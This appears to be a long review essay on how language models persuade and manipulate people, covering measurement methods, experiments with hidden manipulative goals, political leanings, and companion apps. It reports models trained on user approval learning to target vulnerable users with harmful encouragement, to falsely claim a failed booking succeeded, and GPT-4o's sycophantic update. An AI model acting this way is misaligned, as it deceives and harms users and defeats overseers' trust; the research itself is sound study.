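Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If persuasion works by giving people evidence, the debater may not be a concern. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) argues that the recent experiments are therefore good news for human rationality. In the levers study, facts and evidence worked better than the techniques psychologists had recommended, and personal information added little. Language models seem to change minds much as people do, by talking and giving reasons.

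Stafford also expects the damage from dishonest models to be limited, because people who hear lies from a model will trust it less, so it will persuade them less. They will also hear from the other side, especially during an election. Books have been able to spread lies for centuries, and readers have learned to deal with those lies.

But people need time to reject a reason, and usually some knowledge of the subject. At full speed, the AI that beat the expert debaters made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone who did nothing but check them would have about 23 seconds for each. When slowed, the AI made about 12 claims, which would leave 70 seconds for each. It was also less persuasive, though perhaps not only because people had more time to check its claims.

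Lack of knowledge is a problem even for people with plenty of time. They can fairly easily check whether a statement is true, but they can't look up a fact they have never heard of, and the debater leaves such facts out.

A program can also keep talking long after a person would have to stop. *Artificial Influence* cites the developers' own figures for Xiaoice, a companion chatbot, which averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. The paper predicts that persuasive power will shift towards those with money, data and AI expertise. If that happens, people may hear both sides of an issue but far more from the side that can pay for more conversations.

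Models may also win people over partly by their manner, which can't be checked like a fact. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models answer posts on r/ChangeMyView. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Crowdworkers compared these replies with human comments that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases they thought the model's reply was more likely to change it. They were guessing about someone else's mind, so this is weak evidence about persuasion itself.

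A conversation can be unequal without being manipulative. A doctor knows far more than her patients, and a teacher often has more patience for a lesson than her students do. Even the slowed AI did as well as coached debaters, so speed doesn't explain all of its persuasiveness. Manipulation depends on whether the stronger side uses its advantages to help the other person understand or to keep them from looking closely. A debater that stopped to give its sources and the best objection to its case would have the same advantages, but people would be much freer to disagree with it.

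Stafford's hope that people will learn to distrust dishonest models is less convincing, because people would first have to notice the dishonesty. In the contest with the experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt deceived.

Stafford also points out that the more persuasive models were less accurate, and compares this to what philosophers call bullshit, which is saying something without caring whether it is true. Klenk explains manipulation by comparing it to bullshit too. If both comparisons are right, the models in the studies Stafford welcomes persuade with evidence and manipulate at the same time.

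In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o refuted the theories about as well when instructed to be accurate as without that instruction, so a persuader with a true case seems to lose little by sticking to the truth. But accuracy alone doesn't make persuasion fair, because a model instructed to be accurate could still mislead people by selecting which facts to present.

### Manipulation, harm and good ends

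People can agree that an influence is manipulative but disagree about whether it harms anyone, or agree on both but disagree about whether it is justified. They often argue about these three questions as if they were one.

Researchers distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the way someone was influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows, because either can occur without the other. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and the friend has helped her keep to her own decision, but many people would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way to help. A health agent can cause harm without manipulating anyone if it passes on the best available advice and later research shows that advice to be wrong.

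Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. But *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so evidence of manipulation is not enough to show a loss of autonomy. Others think manipulation is wrong because it treats people as machines to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right, which would mean that being manipulative is not what makes an act wrong.

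Good ends can sometimes justify manipulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers would condemn this overall, but they disagree about why. Some think manipulation always counts against an action, even if saving lives counts for more. On this view, the interrogator should use an honest method if an equally good one is available. Others think manipulation is usually wrong but not wrong at all in a case like this, so the interrogator would have no reason to prefer the honest method. Susser and colleagues likewise say that calling a strategy manipulative draws attention to a harm that a greater benefit may justify.

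The charity agent's goal is good, since the money helps children and the donor loses a dollar or two at most. That would be a better excuse for lying if the lie were necessary, but nobody has shown that an invented family raises more money than a true account of what the charity does.

The assistant with the hidden policy did little measurable harm because it hardly changed anyone's mind. A more effective version might do real damage, but the secrecy would be equally objectionable in both. Even supporters of the policy have reason to worry, since an opponent who ran a popular assistant could use the same method. The researchers had told participants that they might see persuasive material, but a company that did this secretly would not have even that limited consent.

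Another defence is that influence is unavoidable. A health agent has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect how people react. So it seems the agent might as well choose the order that leads to the best decision. Critics reply that a man on his way to a job interview can't help bumping into people on a packed underground train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

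## Can manipulation be measured?

Suppose two agents each talk to a hundred parents about a vaccine. In both groups, average confidence rises from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, while a control group stays at 40. One agent explained how doctors had tested the vaccine. The other made up a story about a local child who died without it. An experiment would show the same 20-point effect for both agents, because it compares people's answers and not how they arrived at them.

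The second agent does process harm by the way it influences parents, even if the vaccine protects their children and no outcome harm follows. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) draws this distinction and gives an example of outcome harm without process harm, in which someone takes sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

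El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making. This definition concerns the text and its likely effects, so researchers can apply it without deciding whether the model has intentions. They still have to judge which remarks exploit a bias, and many conversations mix good evidence with manipulation.

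### Counting tactics in transcripts

The cheapest method is to have a language model read transcripts and flag tactics such as guilt trips. It needs no participants, so a developer can use it before releasing a model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether this method also indicates how much people's beliefs change.

In the PUPPET study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a helpful hidden aim or none. On money questions, the harmful aim was to encourage unnecessary spending and the helpful one was to point out cheaper options. In each of these three groups, the model either had a profile of the person or didn't, which made six conditions. Before and after the conversation, people rated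 a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more is generally a good idea even when the risk is high.

GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from four earlier detection methods. Only one score, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, was significantly related to the size of the belief change. Its correlation was 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The scores for manipulative tactics and dishonesty had correlations close to zero.

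The detectors may still find manipulation. Shen and colleagues point out that a conversation can be full of manipulative language that has no effect, and that subtle steering can work without setting off a detector. Much of the measured change may also have been ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, which no detector could predict. Ratings changed by only 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. But the result suggests that counting tactics can't replace an experiment on people.

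The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. According to the paper's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people move, but the detailed results show this consistently only for GPT-4o, which predicted an average change of about 2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted about 5 or 6 points, which was too high. Adding people's personality scores and other personal details made little difference for most models.

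Some of this predictive ability may come from regression to the mean rather than from the conversation. Even a perfect prediction would not solve the original problem, because it would be 20 points for both vaccine agents.

### Recording tactics and effects together

Google DeepMind researchers report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investing and health supplements. In the same experiments, the researchers counted manipulative tactics to measure process harm and tracked changes in belief and behaviour to measure outcome harm.

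In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or make things up, but no prescribed tactics. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many people who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

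| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investing | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, a judge model flagged manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. The extra tactics made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. But with about 500 people in each group, the study could have missed an advantage of up to 10 percentage points.

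On health, by contrast, the model told to manipulate changed people's minds at a rate 14 percentage points higher than the model with only a hidden goal, which did no better than the cards. The manipulative tactics may explain the difference, but it is also true that only one of the two models had instructions to be honest. The researchers can't tell how often either model used the tactics when discussing health, because they checked the judge and counted tactics only in policy conversations.

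They also found that people were less likely to move in the model's direction when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

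The judge is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People themselves disagree about which remarks are manipulative, so a better judge model can't remove this uncertainty.

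The list of tactics also matters. The researchers looked for eight:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group
- casting doubt on people's surroundings and sources
- casting doubt on their own perception
- false promises
- social pressure
- false urgency or scarcity

The charity agent that claimed to have children would probably go undetected, because an ordinary lie is not on the list. A debater that stated only true facts but left out those that hurt its case would probably go undetected too.

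Results also varied between countries, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to take an action the model promoted, such as signing a petition, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A model that seems harmless in one country may therefore need separate tests in another.

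The measure of outcome harm doesn't identify harm either. In the investing task, the model argued for a risky fund with some people and a stable fund with others, and the researchers counted a move in either direction as a success. The funds and supplements were fictitious because the researchers couldn't ethically cause people serious losses. The outcome figures therefore measure how well the model persuaded people, fairly or unfairly, not whether it left them worse off.

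### Scoring answers against the truth

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a conversation moved people towards it. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues did this with a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their main experiment had 1,242 American participants. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer.

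Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" had no written language. A third type asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, which the researchers scored once the date had passed. A follow-up study with 559 people used DeepSeek V3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

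| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +8.3 | −17.5 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who took the quiz alone. Claude's effect was about as large when it deceived people as when it helped them, so a study that didn't check whether people's answers were correct would have found little difference between the two. This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments on GPT-4o.

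People also had money at stake in the quiz. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers won another £10. A wrong answer therefore reduced someone's chance of a bonus but didn't cost them a fixed amount.

Talking to Claude also did a less obvious kind of harm by making people more confident without making them more accurate. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time. People who talked to it got roughly 69% of questions right and had an average confidence of 79%, while people working alone got 70% right and had an average confidence of 67%.

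The revised paper also reports that Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but lost about 1 point of that lead with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, while the human persuaders didn't become less effective. People also followed Claude less often after a question where it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one.

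This gives some support to Stafford's hope that people will learn to distrust dishonest models. But the quiz made dishonesty unusually easy to notice. The model argued for a wrong answer about half the time, people already knew some of the answers, and the researchers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful. Someone whose assistant misleads them once a month, on a subject they know nothing about, would have much less evidence of the dishonesty.

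Accuracy is a good measure of whether people end up believing something true, but not of how they were persuaded. A persuader could raise accuracy by inventing a source for the right answer. Most political disagreements also have no established answer to check beliefs against. Forecasts make it possible to measure accuracy in some of them, such as whether a tax cut will raise employment, but they can't settle whether a tax is fair.

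### Comparing with people who have deliberated

For questions without an answer key, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of AI with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts who disagree. The change shows roughly what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter.

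The researchers took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals included giving every adult $1,000 a month and ending emissions from coal. The researchers then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

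For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to AI with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. Chance would produce a relationship this strong about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for proposals about how chatbots should behave. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this relationship. The six models had very similar effects, though people rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable than the others.

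Hewitt and colleagues think this standard is fair because people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a good way to think about it. Participants in a deliberative poll learn facts, meet people with opposing views and, if they change their minds, do so for reasons they recognise. Nobody has to decide in advance whether an AI should increase or reduce people's support for nuclear power.

A critic would reply that the test compares only results, even though the standard is attractive because of the deliberation behind it. An agent could pass by lying to make people more favourable to solar power, as long as deliberating citizens had also become more favourable to it. The researchers accept that similar changes don't prove similar causes, and advise against training models to match the polls.

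Some evidence also suggests that the two processes differ. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but in the AI conversations it stayed about the same. Individual opinions became more spread out after people talked to AI, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the models told people what they wanted to hear, while the citizens in the polls had to face someone who disagreed.

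Comparing 65 proposals at once can also hide a serious bias on one of them. A company could bias its model on a single proposal that affects its profits, and the overall correlation would hardly change. The researchers therefore recommend looking closely at any large difference, especially one that would benefit the model's maker.

An honest model can fail the comparison if it tells people about research published after the poll that gives them good reason to move in the opposite direction. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much, and they expect some of their remaining questions to go out of date soon. Experts also choose what goes into the briefing material, so the standard inherits any bias in their choices. All the data come from the United States, and people from other political traditions may not accept this kind of deliberation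 as the standard.

### Asking again after revealing the method

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a test of whether shoppers would stand by their choice of book. The researchers revealed which products were sponsored, then let the shoppers reconsider whether to keep the book or take a cash bonus.

They compared the number of people who switched from the book to the cash with the number who switched the other way. Suppose that, of 200 people, 30 switch to the cash and 10 switch to the book. If the revelation made no difference, the 40 switchers should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. The 160 people who didn't switch don't affect the calculation.

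For beliefs, one can calculate how much of the change people keep:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{b_2 - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}$$

Here $b_0$ is the average belief before the conversation, $b_1$ the average after it and $b_2$ the average after people learn how the agent worked. If confidence in a vaccine rises from 40 to 60 and then falls to 55, people have kept 75% of the change. A second group should answer the last question without learning how the agent worked, because some of the change may fade on its own.

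Both the PUPPET researchers and the DeepMind team explained their experiments to participants after the last question about their beliefs. Repeating that question after the explanation would have provided this measure with little extra effort.

The result depends heavily on what people learn at this point. In the conspiracy experiment where Costello and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's claims, the share kept was about −0.4, because belief ended up below its starting level. But that correction both revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims. To test whether people reject a method, rather than a claim they now know is false, researchers would have to reveal the method without saying anything new about the subject.

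Even then, the answer is hard to interpret. Someone who learns that an assistant was secretly instructed to promote a policy may reject a good argument out of anger. Someone else may keep a belief after learning that its source was dishonest, because they have found better reasons for it or don't want to admit they were fooled. Someone like Alice, whose assistant made her content to eat badly, might be grateful to it even after learning exactly what it had done.

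### Where the measures disagree

The table applies all five measures to six invented cases. "Alarm" means the measure would count against the agent, "clear" means it wouldn't, and a dash means it can't give a result. "Tactics that worked" raises an alarm only if the agent used manipulative tactics and people changed their minds.

| Case | Tactics in transcript | Tactics that worked | Accuracy | Deliberation | Endorsement |
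|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up death persuades a parent that a safe vaccine is worth having | Alarm | Alarm | Clear | Clear | Alarm |
| True but selected facts persuade a parent that a safe vaccine is dangerous | Clear | Clear | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| An assistant with secret orders gives a fair argument for a policy | Clear | Clear | – | Clear | Alarm |
| A charity agent tries a guilt trip and the donor ignores it | Alarm | Clear | – | – | – |
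| An agent changes someone's mind with research newer than the poll | Clear | Clear | Clear | Alarm | Clear |
| A companion app makes a user feel guilty about seeing friends, and she comes to prefer staying in | Alarm | Alarm | – | – | Clear |

Every pair of measures gives conflicting results for at least one case. In the first vaccine case, the agent invented a death to support a true conclusion. A developer who scored only the accuracy of the conclusion would approve this, but one who counted manipulative tactics would not. In the second, the agent selected true facts to support a false conclusion, which would pass the count of tactics but fail on accuracy.

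The endorsement results are the least certain because they depend on how people react. They are based on the assumptions that the parent in the first case feels deceived, the parent in the second learns which facts the agent left out, and the user in the third resents the secret orders. The companion app does not count as manipulative on this measure because its user has come to like the life it pushed her into.

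A developer could investigate whenever any measure flags an agent. That would catch every agent in the table that did something objectionable, but also the one that told someone about new research. A person would then have to read the conversation and decide whether the agent had given good reasons.

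## Do agents steer people when nobody has told them to?

The researchers chose the hidden aims in the PUPPET study, and the assistant that argued about basic income was following its system prompt. An ordinary chatbot may have no such instructions but could still influence people. Training may have given it persuasive habits or a political leaning, or rewarded it for pleasing users. The company that runs it may also profit from a particular choice, in which case someone other than the user did ask for the influence.

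### Persuasive habits

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. A language model playing the user put the question to one of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and then continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting.

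Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in 99.96% of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

These figures sound more alarming than they are. The most common technique, in 68.9% of replies, was logical appeal, and people who ask for advice usually want reasons. A long list also makes it easy to find something. If each of the 40 techniques had an independent 10% chance of appearing in a reply, the share of replies with at least one would be

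$$1 - 0.9^{40} = 98.5\%$$

Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. Their users were simulated, so they also couldn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

The models encouraged users in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall. When instructed to persuade, they invited users to reflect in 3.7% of replies, 17.6 percentage points less often than without such instructions. Ordinary replies therefore seem to leave people more room to think than deliberate attempts to persuade them.

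A chatbot's habits can also affect people's feelings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day pilot of a chatbot for relationship advice and found that it sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation. Before the main study, they had to instruct it not to do this.

### A leaning without orders to persuade

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured how a model's own leaning affects people. They asked 616 people to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud for about ten minutes with the since-retired GPT-4o, while a control group recorded their views alone. Some versions of the model had instructions to maintain one of the two positions, but none had instructions to persuade.

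Even with no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, relative to the control group. This is equivalent to 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the 9 to 14 points typical of models told to persuade. When the model was told to maintain that view, it moved people 0.96 points towards it. When told to maintain the opposite, it moved them only 0.38 points the other way.

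The model also argued differently for the two sides. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it used cautious language in 89% of conversations and addressed the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. Its own leaning may explain this, but widely accepted arguments for that position may also be harder to find. People may also express more approval of feminism after speaking to a partner than after speaking to a recorder, whatever the partner's leaning.

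In an earlier experiment, Potter, Lai and colleagues (*Hidden Persuaders*, 2024) had American voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models. The models had no instructions to persuade, but Biden's lead among the voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations. This is a before-and-after comparison, so part of the change might have happened without the conversations.

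In a preregistered experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models left to talk naturally had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided to count as meaningful. Models told to argue for one side moved opinions over 10 percentage points further. The three experiments used different models and topics, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model's own leaning may move people a little on some topics, but telling it to argue for one side moves them much more.

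These leanings seem to come largely from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues gave survey questions to three models before and after post-training, and placed the answers on a scale from about −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican). On questions from 2022, all three models moved left after post-training, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. This shift doesn't mean that anyone intended a political leaning, or that training rewarded the models for spreading one.

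A deployer can also give a model a leaning with a single line of text. *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jillian Fisher and colleagues secretly added text such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything participants wrote. The 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and divided a city's budget between four services. Those who talked to a biased model moved towards its side more than those who talked to the unaltered one. For example, Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety.

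About half of the people who used a biased model noticed the bias, but it influenced them just as much as it influenced those who didn't notice. The biased models framed the budget in different terms from the neutral one, such as security or fairness, but didn't use more persuasion techniques. An audit that only counts techniques could therefore miss the difference.

### What happens when approval is the reward?

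Post-training can use people's approval as a reward, but people differ in what they approve of. Suppose a chatbot advises users who are tempted to go back to drugs. Most users give a thumbs-up to sound advice 80% of the time and to encouragement to use again 10% of the time. For 2% of users, those rates are 20% and 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
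| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the users who like it | 80.2% |

Training will favour the last of these if the chatbot can tell the users apart. Average approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which a developer might not notice, but one user in fifty gets dangerous advice every time.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to steer people without being told to. They trained the small model Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, 2% of the users approved when the model supported their harmful wishes. The model learned to encourage those wishes in these users and to give the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and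 the original.

In another task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed without users seeing the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

The researchers had written the weaknesses into the simulated users' prompts, and no real users were involved. Two companies have since reported the results of training models on real users' reactions.

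In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much the reward depended on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million user messages.

| Weight on hearts in the reward | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" |
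|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version trained with the higher weight on hearts sometimes did so when the user didn't want to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sounded more cheerful. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

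The influence here was mild, since the model only got people to press a heart. The test didn't measure their beliefs. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The model in the 2024 simulations singled out users who were easy to please, but Han and colleagues don't report that theirs did.

The other, more worrying case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

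OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Agreement as influence

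Flattery is a form of steering too, because agreeing with people can make them surer of what they already think. It can push people on opposite sides further apart, so the effect may not show up in a group average.

A model may drift towards agreement even when told to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against people's views on controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The 266 American participants rated their opinions before and after the debate, and the model gave its own rating afterwards.

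People who debated the model changed their opinions by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, counting changes in either direction. That was little more than the 0.75 points among people who only read a statement. The model's rating changed by 1.19 points. In 133 debates, the person and the model moved closer together without swapping positions, and in 89 of these the model moved more than the person did.

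When the model had information about the person's background and opinions, its rating moved by 1.48 points, 0.29 more than without it. That difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The model also started firmly on the opposite side, which left it more room to move towards the person than away. Part of the shift may have occurred because the model followed its instruction less closely as the conversation went on. Researchers could measure how much by having the model debate a partner who never defended a position.

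It is less clear how much flattery changes opinions. Frantzi and colleagues had a model look for flattery in their transcripts, and they counted avoiding any real challenge to the user's view as flattery. It found flattery in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model's instructions. People who had been flattered felt that the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change measurably more.

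Very few conversations were free of flattery, so the study could have missed an effect of about half a point. That is larger than the effect of the model without an assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which flattering replies strengthened people's convictions and made them less willing to take responsibility.

### What the owner wants

The owner of a chatbot can change what it says to everyone at once. When Grok began talking about "white genocide" to people who had asked about baseball, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. The closest measurement of such a change's effect comes from the basic income experiment, where the hidden instruction hardly changed people's opinions. Grok's remarks were much easier to notice, so they may have annoyed more people than they persuaded.

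Sponsored recommendations are a more ordinary conflict of interest. A shopper can scroll past an advertisement on a search page, but a shopping agent can present a sponsored book as a match for the tastes she has just described and leave out a book that would suit her better. A shop could measure this influence by choosing at random which books to sponsor. If it sponsors a fifth of its books and those books make up a third of its sales, the extra 13 percentage points are due to sponsorship rather than quality.

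Companion apps depend on people coming back, so their makers have a reason to let the agent ask about yesterday's quarrel, say that it missed the user, or sound hurt when she leaves. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the models were, meaning how much the models encouraged users to treat them as a social partner.

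Over the month, people sought out the AI more but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. People became most attached to models that were only moderately relationship-seeking. A company that adjusted its app to bring people back might therefore settle on a level of warmth that no one would find manipulative.

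Training can also give a model such an interest. Meta's researchers chose hearts as a reward partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They also suggest trying retention itself as a reward, which would give a model little incentive to end conversations early.

### Does getting to know the user make a difference?

In their main study, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

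With all three versions of the chatbot, people felt closer to it each day, found it more useful and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. These figures leave out lasting differences between people, which makes them larger than conventional standardised differences. The version with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions on how to personalise probably put people off.

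Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. People in every group disclosed more personal information each day, but disclosure rose fastest with the version that had memory. After five days, people who had used this version or the one without personal information were also less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using a questionnaire makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

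The researchers attribute most of the changes to repeated use. That is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about one's relationships every day for a week.

### Learned or accidental?

Nearly everything a language model says is learned in some sense, but it is harder to show that training favoured a behaviour because of its effect on people. The best evidence comes from comparing versions of a model that differ only in the reward used to train them. If the behaviour becomes more common as the reward for it increases, and the training data show that it earned that reward, the behaviour is unlikely to be an accident. The evidence is stronger if the model behaves this way mainly with people on whom the behaviour works.

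The model that Williams and colleagues trained meets every part of the test, but only with simulated users. Meta's experiment used real users and meets every part except targeting, which it didn't show. The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. OpenAI traced the flattery to the update, but the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI didn't report testing a version that lacked only the new reward.

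Comparing models before and after post-training shows that training produced their political leanings, but this may be because the people who rated answers preferred some to others, not because the model gained anything from changing a user's mind. The voice study and the debates about controversial topics each used one finished model, so neither can show why its model behaved as it did. In the Fisher experiment and the trial of relationship-seeking models, the researchers introduced the behaviour themselves, and Grok's behaviour came from a changed prompt.

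Outside researchers can rarely run the decisive comparison on a commercial chatbot, because they would need to know what it was rewarded for in training and have access to versions the company never released.

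## When may a healthcare agent steer a patient?

A healthcare agent usually shares its patient's aim of getting the patient well, so its steering is easier to defend than a shopping agent's. But illness makes people easier to steer. Someone in pain or afraid of a diagnosis may not have the energy to question what they hear, and few patients know enough medicine to do so.

Doctors also need a patient's informed consent. The patient has to understand the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, including no treatment, and then agree without undue pressure. A competent adult may refuse even a treatment that would save their life. Medical evidence can show what a treatment is likely to do, but not how much a patient should mind its side effects or value an extra year of life. In shared decision-making, the doctor therefore contributes medical knowledge, the patient explains what matters to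 them, and they choose together. If an agent changes what matters to a patient to get them to agree, their agreement is no longer good evidence of what they wanted.

### Vaccination

The trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot in China is good evidence that a healthcare agent can affect what people do. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 180 whole school classes, so parents in the control group were less likely to hear about the chatbot from classmates' parents. Within two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine and 75 had a booking, compared with 1 and 24 in the control group.

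Parents mostly chose what to talk about. They typically logged in once, for a session of about three minutes. Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects. On a ten-point test of HPV knowledge and the ability to spot rumours, the chatbot group's average rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the control group's barely changed.

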